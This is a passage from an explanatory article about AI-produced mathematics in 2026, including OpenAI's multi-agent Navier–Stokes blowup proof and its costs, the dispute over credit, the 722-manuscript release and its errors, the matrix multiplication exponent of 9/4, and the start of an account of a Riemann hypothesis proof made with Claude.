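- B: The same is true in a space that repeats itself, like a pattern of floor tiles.
- C: In unlimited space, some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force lead to a breakdown.
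- D: The same breakdown can happen in a repeating space.

A and C could both be true, because C allows an outside force and A does not. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the problem because they assume that any blowup would happen with or without it. A proof of C therefore solves the prize problem as written, but it leaves open whether a blowup can happen without a force, which is the question many experts had in mind.

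### What OpenAI's agents proved

The agents proved C and D. The main theorem of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026) is that for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only in a limited region and for a limited time, that sets a resting fluid in motion and makes its speed grow without bound by time 1. The total kinetic energy stays bounded.

Any flow can satisfy the first equation if one defines the force f as whatever makes the equation balance. But if the flow's speed goes to infinity, that force normally does too, which the prize problem doesn't allow. The agents had to find a flow in which the individual terms of the equation become infinite but cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

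The flow they found is a vortex that shrinks as it speeds up. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and escapes along it, upwards and downwards. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2), while its speed grows in proportion to τ^(−1/2−h), where h is a fixed positive number below 0.01. So when τ falls to a hundredth of its value, the radius falls to a tenth and the speed rises slightly more than tenfold. The kinetic energy per unit volume is proportional to the square of the speed, so it rises about a hundredfold, but the core's volume falls almost a thousandfold. The total energy in the core therefore shrinks towards zero even as the speed becomes infinite.

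The forces inside the core almost balance on their own, but they don't in a ring around it, where the vortex joins the slower fluid outside. Keeping the flow going there would take an infinite force. To avoid this, the proof adds small ripples, or pulses, to the ring. A tiny outside force starts each pulse, the surrounding flow amplifies it, and viscosity eventually damps it out. Meanwhile, the pulse carries momentum between parts of the ring. With the right arrangement of pulses, this transport cancels the infinite part of the force that would otherwise be needed, and further corrections leave only a smooth force.

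### How the run went

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August, according to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On Tuesday 1 September its researchers heard a rumor that somebody had resolved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They decided to try the new model on the six that were still open, including Navier–Stokes, and on a few other important problems.

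The agents worked in groups of different sizes. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, the staff gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so only part of the effort went to looking for a blowup.

The staff also set some problems they expected to be easier, including the blowup question for the frictionless Euler equations. The team of nearly 100 agents surprised the staff by solving it in about 50 hours. The agents found a blowup in the unforced version, in which the fluid starts out moving smoothly and no outside force acts on it.

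After seeing the Euler proof, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof to work from. When training produced a better version of the model, they switched the agents to it. They had encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received some of these insights. Its roughly 10,000 agents worked at the same time and finished on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then spent a further 17 hours on the Lean version.

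The 10,000 agents probably did not all work on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours. The Euler run took about 50 hours, and staff moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after it succeeded. Even if the Euler agents were among the first to start, the enlarged team had at most 38 hours.

### Agent-hours, tokens and cost

| | Unforced Euler | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at one time | nearly 100 | about 10,000 in the successful group | not published |
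| Elapsed time | about 50 hours | about 88 hours | not published |
| Agent-hours | about 5,000 | at most about 880,000 | not published |
| Messages between agents | not published | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | not published | about 130 billion | about 300 billion |
| Price of that output at GPT-6 Astra's public rate | not published | about $6.5 million | about $15 million |

If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent running day and night. This is an upper limit. If the team was small until the last 38 hours, the total was closer to 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 years.

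The 130 billion tokens average 13 million for each of the 10,000 agents, which is nearly 10 million words, or about a hundred long books. The average may be somewhat lower, since the total may include agents in other groups that worked on the same problem. At 13 million tokens, each agent would have written about 40 tokens per second over 88 hours, or about 95 per second over 38 hours. Models can write at either speed, so we can't tell from the token count how long the full team worked.

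OpenAI's own cost estimates are vague. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", and Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, told Quanta Magazine it was several million. The company also said at a news conference that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*

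Willison arrived at the same $15 million by pricing the 300 billion tokens for all the problems at GPT-6 Astra's public rate, which works out at $50 per million. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. This estimate is rough because the agents ran on a more capable model with no public price. It also leaves out input tokens, which providers charge for as well, and these agents had a lot to read. The headline of Latent Space's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours using Astra-next* gives a much higher figure, over $40 million. For 130 billion tokens, that would be about six times Astra's rate, and the headline doesn't explain the figure.

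These figures exclude the cost of training the model and staff salaries, but all are well above the $1 million prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim.

### What the 88 hours leave out

The problem had been unsolved for 92 years, counting from Leray's 1934 paper. Dividing that by 88 hours gives a speed-up of about 9,000. But this ratio is based on how long the problem was open, so it counts all progress since 1934 as the agents' work.

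For most of that time, people expected the opposite answer. Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes". Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a blowup in the Euler equations for a fluid inside a cylinder. They then proved the blowup by accounting for every possible numerical error. Most researchers followed them in using computers.

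Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa took another route, which used an outside force and needed no computer. Their method builds a flow in layers. Each layer adds a small ripple to the existing flow, which amplifies the ripple until it dominates the motion and the next layer can begin (Tao 2026). An infinite cascade of layers produces a blowup. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the layers added up to a force that was not smooth, so the method did not meet the prize's requirements.

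If one counts from Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis, which introduced these techniques, the problem had been nearly solvable for about five years, and the ratio falls from 9,000 to about 500. Experts could see that a solution was near. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

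Labour is harder to compare because nobody has counted the human hours. The upper limit of 880,000 agent-hours equals 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. Five mathematicians working full time since 1934 would have put in slightly more than that. The human total is probably higher, since this was a central problem with a large literature. The agents may well have used less labour than people had, but they could read that literature, and many of the human hours went into producing it.

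The rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems also helped, even though it was wrong. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster in his own time, had in fact found a blowup in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. OpenAI says its staff didn't learn from the rumor which problems to try or how to solve them, but that it gave them a reason to spend millions of dollars that week. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumor of a bug can now be enough for somebody to find it, because they know the search is worth paying for. Tao warned that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumor can set off so large an effort.

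During the run, OpenAI's staff chose the easier problems, recognized that the Euler proof mattered, moved the agents, gave them that proof and arranged the exchange of ideas between groups. These decisions directed the research but weren't steps in the proof itself. It isn't clear how much longer the agents would have taken without this direction. OpenAI hasn't said how many people were involved or how many hours they worked.

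The staff could also wait to see which problem the agents could solve. Of the 300 billion tokens, the agents used 170 billion, or 57%, on problems other than Navier–Stokes. Some of those tokens produced the Euler proof, but OpenAI announced no solution to any of the other five Millennium problems from this run. OpenAI chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes only after seeing what the agents could do, so the wider search helped it find a problem they could solve. Somebody who wanted only Navier–Stokes solved might still not count the tokens used on other problems.

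The model's training began before the 88-hour run and continued during it. An improved version arrived midway, so the 88 hours don't measure the speed of any single model. It would still be wrong to count all of the training as time spent on this one theorem, because the model has many other uses and people don't usually count a mathematician's education as part of the time a proof takes.

The 88 hours also exclude the time people need to understand the proof. The manuscript is 166 pages long, and mathematicians told NPR two weeks later that they believed it was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians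 before it will consider a solution.

### Whether 10,000 agents were necessary

OpenAI didn't run a smaller team under the same conditions, so the result can't show how much the extra agents helped. The published facts are consistent with at least two possibilities. With the same model, the Euler proof and the pooled insights, 100 agents might have needed 200 hours, in which case using a hundred times as many cut the time by a little more than half. Or 100 agents might never have found the proof, in which case the larger number was decisive.

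The Euler result shows that a team of about 100 could solve a famous problem in two days, but it can't replace this comparison. The two problems differ in difficulty, and besides being larger, the Navier–Stokes team had the Euler proof, a better model for part of the time, and ideas from other groups. Later results from single agents running the same model, which the next section covers, also suggest that a large team isn't always necessary.

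The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced 130 billion tokens, or about 48,000 tokens (36,000 words) per message. This ratio suggests that thousands of agents searched separately and occasionally reported back, rather than working closely together. But a single message may have contained the key idea, and no one outside OpenAI can check this without the logs.

### Whether the agents worked independently of Buckmaster and Alpöge

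If the agents drew on other people's unpublished work, the 88 hours would be an even less fair measure of what AI can do from scratch. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with help from several AI models. They found their blowup proof for the forced Euler equations on 15 August and had a Lean-verified version a week later. Buckmaster put drafts into Codex throughout. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. He also found it suspicious that OpenAI had used a smooth force, an approach that "almost nobody" else he knew of was pursuing. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data, and that he was not accusing anyone.

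OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release on 7 September. The company said in its announcement that it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

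The timing gives some grounds for suspicion. Understanding AI reports that Buckmaster first wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, two days into the run, to say that the rumors were probably about his work. Buckmaster is known for research on fluids, so OpenAI could have inferred from the message which problem to concentrate on. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler result, and there is no public evidence that anyone passed a hint to the agents.

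The mathematics mostly favours OpenAI's account. The use of a force needs no special explanation, because the staff gave the agents versions C and D of the official problem, which both allow one. The agents also solved the unforced Euler problem, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced one. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Bubeck's statement that the agents solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but describes the full Navier–Stokes proof as following a method similar to the pair's. Both proofs use a larger flow to amplify small ripples. In Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, however, the ripples take over and cause the blowup, while in OpenAI's proof the vortex blows up and the ripples only keep the force smooth.

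So the agents probably did not copy the pair's unpublished proof, although outsiders can't verify what went into the model's training. They depended much more on published work. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Using published work is normal in mathematics, but it means the agents started their 88 hours with other people's ideas. OpenAI's paper doesn't name either man in its survey of earlier research, though Popular AI reports that the paper places its construction in a line of work that includes theirs.

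### The unforced proofs of November 2026

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls it stronger than OpenAI's result, which left open the possibility that a fluid always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the method as one of the expected paths to the result. The first step is to use a computer to build an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning that it repeats its pattern at ever smaller scales and higher speeds. The second step is to prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one. The method is closer to the approach Hou and Luo popularized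 than to the forced constructions of September.

The same day, the pair and Matei Coiculescu released a proof of blowup for the unforced Euler equations. OpenAI's agents had already resolved that question in September, but the new proof is written for people to read. Both November proofs have Lean versions, and Tao says both involved heavy use of AI. He finds the Navier–Stokes paper readable in a technical sense and its strategy broadly clear, but thinks it needs more work to be a properly written proof.

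Tao does not say how long these proofs took. The pair released their forced results on 7 September, and the unforced proofs followed 74 days later. That is the longest the unforced work could have taken if they started it only after the September release. But Buckmaster had the necessary expertise well before then. In a July talk, whose abstract theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on Mastodon, he described how to turn precise numerical solutions of fluid equations into proofs of self-similar blowup. The technique, interval arithmetic, calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values, which puts a guaranteed limit on every rounding error. About 14 months passed between the start of his collaboration with Alpöge and the unforced proofs.

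The November result is stronger than OpenAI's, and two named mathematicians directed the work themselves, so comparing it with OpenAI's run would be useful. But without figures for the agents, tokens or hours the mathematicians used, nobody can say whether their approach was more efficient than OpenAI's or slower.

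## Hundreds of results at about three hours of computing each: OpenAI's October 2026 release

The model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also produced hundreds of other results, each with far less computing than that proof took. OpenAI released them on 6 October 2026 and said that nearly every one came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If so, the release is the best evidence yet of what one agent can do in mathematics. It also gave mathematicians far more proofs than they could check, a problem they had already faced on a small scale in August.

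### Ten results in August for about $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its forthcoming major model. They settled or advanced open questions in several fields, including how densely spheres can fill very high-dimensional space. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts ran to 249 pages and that every result had a complete Lean proof.

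According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That covers all ten, or about $200 each, although Willison (2026) took it to mean up to $2,000 per problem. The estimate uses the public price of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and leaves out writing the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. It also leaves out failed attempts, and OpenAI didn't say how many there were. If nine out of ten attempts failed and each cost as much as a success, each result would have cost about $2,000.

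In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, two mathematicians complained that OpenAI had not credited earlier work. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that the key step of another result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, but it later changed this wording. The complaints also affect the comparison with human speed, because a problem was not stuck for ten years if people published a crucial idea for it in 2019.

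Levent Alpöge of Anthropic reported that the public Claude Fable model reproduced roughly half of the results within 24 hours, according to Harvey (2026) in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Alpöge works for an OpenAI competitor, and repeating the results was easier than finding them because by then everyone knew that the problems had solutions and whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Still, the report suggests that much of the August work didn't require an unreleased model.

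### What OpenAI released in October

The October release contained 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 "families". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. The manuscripts came from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, because its existing mathematics tests had become too easy.

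Most of the results came from one fixed procedure. According to a line Zvi quotes from the model's prompt, even if a problem was "open", "the intention is that you should resolve it". Barreto and Price had given GPT-5.2 Pro similar encouragement in January. The exceptions include a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the next section covers, and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem.

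OpenAI made the claim about single agents to Scientific American. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, responded that people should treat it as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* repeats a report that OpenAI published no prompts, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) say in *On mass-produced math* that ten of the proofs come with their prompts.

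In Leech and colleagues' breakdown of the 372 families, OpenAI describes 63% of the problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 families (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the results prove or disprove general statements by argument, so luck in finding a counterexample, which Litt suspected in the unit distance case, can't explain the collection.

Some of the problems were central to their fields. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the computer science results, including a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even good approximate answers to many problems are hard to compute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. OpenAI claims to have resolved 90 of the 500 open problems that an AI ranked as the most important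 in mathematics, though an AI's ranking is weak evidence of what mathematicians value.

### What "three hours" measures

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used computing equivalent to "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". ChatGPT Pro is a paid service that puts extra computing into each answer. The figure measures an amount of computing by how long ChatGPT Pro would take to use it. An agent on faster hardware could finish sooner, and one that had to wait for other programs would take longer. Some journalists took the figure for elapsed time. For example, *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, from the Czech broadcaster ČT24, says that calculating a result took three hours on average.

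Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of this computing uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes run used 6,500 times as many tokens as even the top of that range. OpenAI hasn't given figures for individual problems, so some results may have needed many times the average amount of computing.

As OpenAI words it, the three-hour average covers only results, not failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts also took three hours, the whole evaluation would have used 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, or about 32 hours for each family released and 51 hours for each problem fully solved. At the prices Leech and colleagues suggest, each released family would have cost between about $1,100 and $11,000. As with AlphaProof Nexus, failed attempts may have run longer than successful ones, which would raise these figures.

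OpenAI has not published how long the whole batch took. One agent working through 4,000 problems at three hours each would need 500 days, while 4,000 agents starting together might finish in the time the slowest one takes. Hindustan Times says the work took "a matter of weeks". Using many agents this way is much simpler than in the Navier–Stokes run, because agents with separate problems don't need to exchange ideas or wait for each other.

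### Why 372 out of 4,000 is not a success rate

OpenAI posed 4,000 problems and reported 372 families of results, a ratio of 9.3%, but the share of problems solved is probably higher. One family can answer several questions. The Unique Games family, for instance, also has separate direct proofs about Max-Cut and Vertex Cover, two standard problems about networks that researchers had studied in their own right. OpenAI also released only results it judged significant, according to IBTimes Australia, so the model may have solved other problems on the list that weren't included.

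The rate could also be too high. Counting only the 234 problems that OpenAI describes as fully solved lowers it to 5.9%, and some proofs without Lean code may turn out to be wrong. Part of the release may not have come from the list of 4,000. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked about this.

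The choice of problems also affects the rate. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. An easier list or a looser way of counting could explain the difference, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the problems. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the failures, as Sutherland has asked it to do.

Counts from other sources can be less reliable. The website Left to Solve lists 2,616 problems as solved, seven times OpenAI's 372 families, but its total includes results that were already known and questions that were misstated. The same two faults spoiled early counts of Erdős problems, and they make any AI system look better than it is.

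### One result in detail: multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers spend much of their time multiplying matrices, especially when they run AI models. If two matrices each have n rows and n columns, their product has n² entries. The textbook method computes each entry by multiplying n pairs of numbers and adding the results, so it needs about n³ multiplications.

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the method can be repeated on smaller and smaller blocks. For n-by-n matrices, the work then grows by a factor of 7 rather than 8 each time n doubles. This gives about n^2.807 operations, because 2^2.807 is about 7. Mathematicians call the lowest exponent that any method can approach the exponent of matrix multiplication. Nobody knew its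 value, but many researchers hoped it was exactly 2. It could not be lower, because the product has n² entries.

By 2024 the best known upper limit was about 2.371, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI's paper of 2 October lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared this to Bob Beamon's 1968 long jump, which broke the world record by a very large margin.

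| Exponent | Where it comes from | Operations for n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Textbook method | 1 trillion |
| 2.807 | Strassen, 1969 | about 170 billion |
| 2.371 | Record before October 2026 | about 3 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI, October 2026 | 1 billion |
| 2 | What many researchers hoped for | 100 million |

The numbers in the table show how the work grows with n, not how long a real computer would take. They leave out constant factors, which can be enormous, and the new method doesn't make computers any faster in practice.

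The October paper dealt with matrices of complex numbers. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that a separate proof gives the same limit in every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have re-proved the October result. Re-proving a result is stronger evidence than a referee's approval, because it requires understanding why the result is true.

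A faster method shows only that the exponent is at most 9/4. Proving that no method can do better is a different kind of problem, and Aaronson said he was surprised that anyone could prove a lower limit above 2. OpenAI published such a proof on 24 November. It shows that, for any n of at least 2, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million operations.

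The proof is by contradiction and uses the task of checking whether a list contains a repeated element. A network of simple operations can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. If the exponent were below 9/4, fast matrix multiplication could be used to merge the networks for many separate lists into one. The merged network would be smaller than any network that can do the job, so the exponent can't be below 9/4. Together with the October result, this shows that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

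Lean has checked the exponent for methods that don't use division, a slightly narrower result than the paper's theorem. Kasanmascheff mentions a conflicting claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the exponent is 2. The claim with a machine-checked proof is much more likely to be right.

Dividing the 57 years the question had been open by three hours gives a speed-up of about 170,000, but the three hours are an average of computing time over many problems, not elapsed time. A more modest comparison uses the pace of earlier progress. Between 1969 and 2024 people lowered the exponent from 2.807 to 2.371, and at that average pace the next drop of 0.121 would have taken about 15 years. The November result certainly took more than three hours. In a post quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開* (2026), someone who appears to be an OpenAI researcher writes that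 the model had been working on the lower bound since the October release. That could be as long as seven weeks, and dividing 57 years by seven weeks would give a speed-up of only a little over 400.

### Errors and corrections

OpenAI withdrew its three faulty manuscripts less than a day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and stating assumptions more clearly, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for new mathematics.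 But the figure covers only errors found within days, in papers that few people had read.

The withdrawals also show how errors spread when one model writes papers that build on each other. One of the most important results in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on new results from two other papers in the release, and nobody had confirmed those results by 10 October. Even if specialists find no mistake in the proof, they can't call the theorem proved until someone has checked both papers too.

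At release, 127 problems had Lean code, 34% of the total. Four days later, Leech and colleagues gave 42%, which would be about 156 families. OpenAI may have added some in between, or the two counts may include different things. A later Infobae report still gives about 42% of the main results, so the share doesn't seem to have risen quickly. A Lean proof of a family's main result doesn't necessarily cover the companion papers. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and warns that unformalized results could have problems.

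Zvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more by now if it weren't. The argument has some merit, especially for the famous problems, which attracted the most readers, but it is much less convincing for an obscure result that perhaps five people in the world could check. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified papers first, which would have spared readers much of this uncertainty.

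### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A correct Lean proof can still leave the accompanying paper unchecked. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a study of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge published on 6 October. The team found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians working through the paper had assumed that the argument they were reading had been checked in Lean.

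The formal statements also need to be checked against the original problems. On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in the release matched. Some are quick to check. The statement of the Riemann result is only nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the function involved, which leaves little room for a mistake. Statements that depend on many new definitions take longer.

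A committee later went through this process for a much longer proof. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations behind several of the fundamental forces. The proof runs to 1,147 pages in ordinary mathematical language and about a million lines in Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version addressed the right problem. They added that they "do not claim to fully understand" the long written proof.

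Two weeks is very fast for a proof of that size. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts that referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres, and still couldn't certify all of it. Lean has shortened the time it takes to become confident that a theorem is true, but the physicists' remark suggests that it has done little to shorten the time it takes to understand why.

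The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told the reporters that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the problem stayed open for its last thirty years mainly because too few people were willing and able to do a very long calculation.

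### Reading 722 manuscripts

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 of the manuscripts, all close to his field of number theory. Infobae, citing New Scientist, reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one of those had a Lean proof. He expects the results to take time to be accepted. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even going through the roughly 40 pages of summaries overwhelming.

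If a specialist needs one 40-hour working week to check the main proof of a family, which is optimistic for papers of over 100 pages, the roughly 216 families without Lean code would take 8,640 hours, or more than four working years. Producing them took about 650 hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. People can share the checking too, and 216 specialists could in principle finish in a week. But few people are qualified to check a given proof, they are busy with other work, and some papers can't be settled until others are.

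The writing makes it slower still. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". But the quality varies, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

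Many critics object mainly to the practice of testing AI models on open problems. In September, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter warning that companies could shut down lines of research early by using open problems this way, without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed it. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had said it did not endorse testing closed models on such problems. The Association for Human Mathematics went further, calling the release "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*. Terence Tao said in a lecture three days after the release that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harming mathematics.

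Others were thrilled. Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers, who said that a person who had proved the Riemann result would receive "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the day began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes solution. The two camps disagree less about the facts than it may seem, because a proof can be correct and important but badly explained. The enthusiasts are mostly talking about the theorems, while the critics are talking about what mathematicians can learn from them. Martin Hairer, who signed the letter and sits on the advisory group, says the importance of a problem eventually depends on the new avenues it opens up.

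One such avenue was in the November paper on matrix multiplication. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that one of its intermediate steps was a major theorem in its own right, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The theorem concerns the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list of n elements for repeats. For general circuits, earlier work on problems like this had only shown that the number must grow in proportion to n. The new argument shows that it must grow faster than n, by a factor of at least a small power of log n. Williams called the question "almost a black hole for research from the early 1970s". OpenAI hadn't announced the theorem, and Zamir isn't sure that anyone there had noticed it. A separate preprint of the result appeared on 4 December, ten days after the original paper, and Lean has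 not yet fully checked it.

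## The Riemann hypothesis in six weeks: a mathematician working with Claude

On 20 November 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI's big release, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked on Navier–Stokes with Tristan Buckmaster, found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Most of OpenAI's October results came from an agent working alone on a single prompt, whereas Alpöge, a specialist who had prepared for the problem for years, chose the approach and worked with Claude to the end. Another mathematician had spent nearly 12 years on the same problem without AI, which provides a rare human baseline.

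### Zeros and prime numbers

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. For the first trillion whole numbers it predicts about 37.6 billion primes and misses by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of such errors to the zeta function:

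ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Here s can be a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum gives a finite answer only when the real part is above 1, but the function has a standard extension to every other complex number except 1. A zero is a value of s at which the function equals 0. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and these are well understood. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line in the complex plane.

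Each of these other zeros adds an error to the estimate of the primes, and that error grows roughly as x^β, where β is the zero's real part. When x grows a hundredfold, the error from a zero on the line grows about tenfold, while the error from a zero with real part 0.9 would grow about 63-fold. The proof shows that all of these zeros lie on the line, so the total error can never grow much faster than √x. It also makes theorems of many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis.

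Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function help count particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7.

### The failed attempts in August

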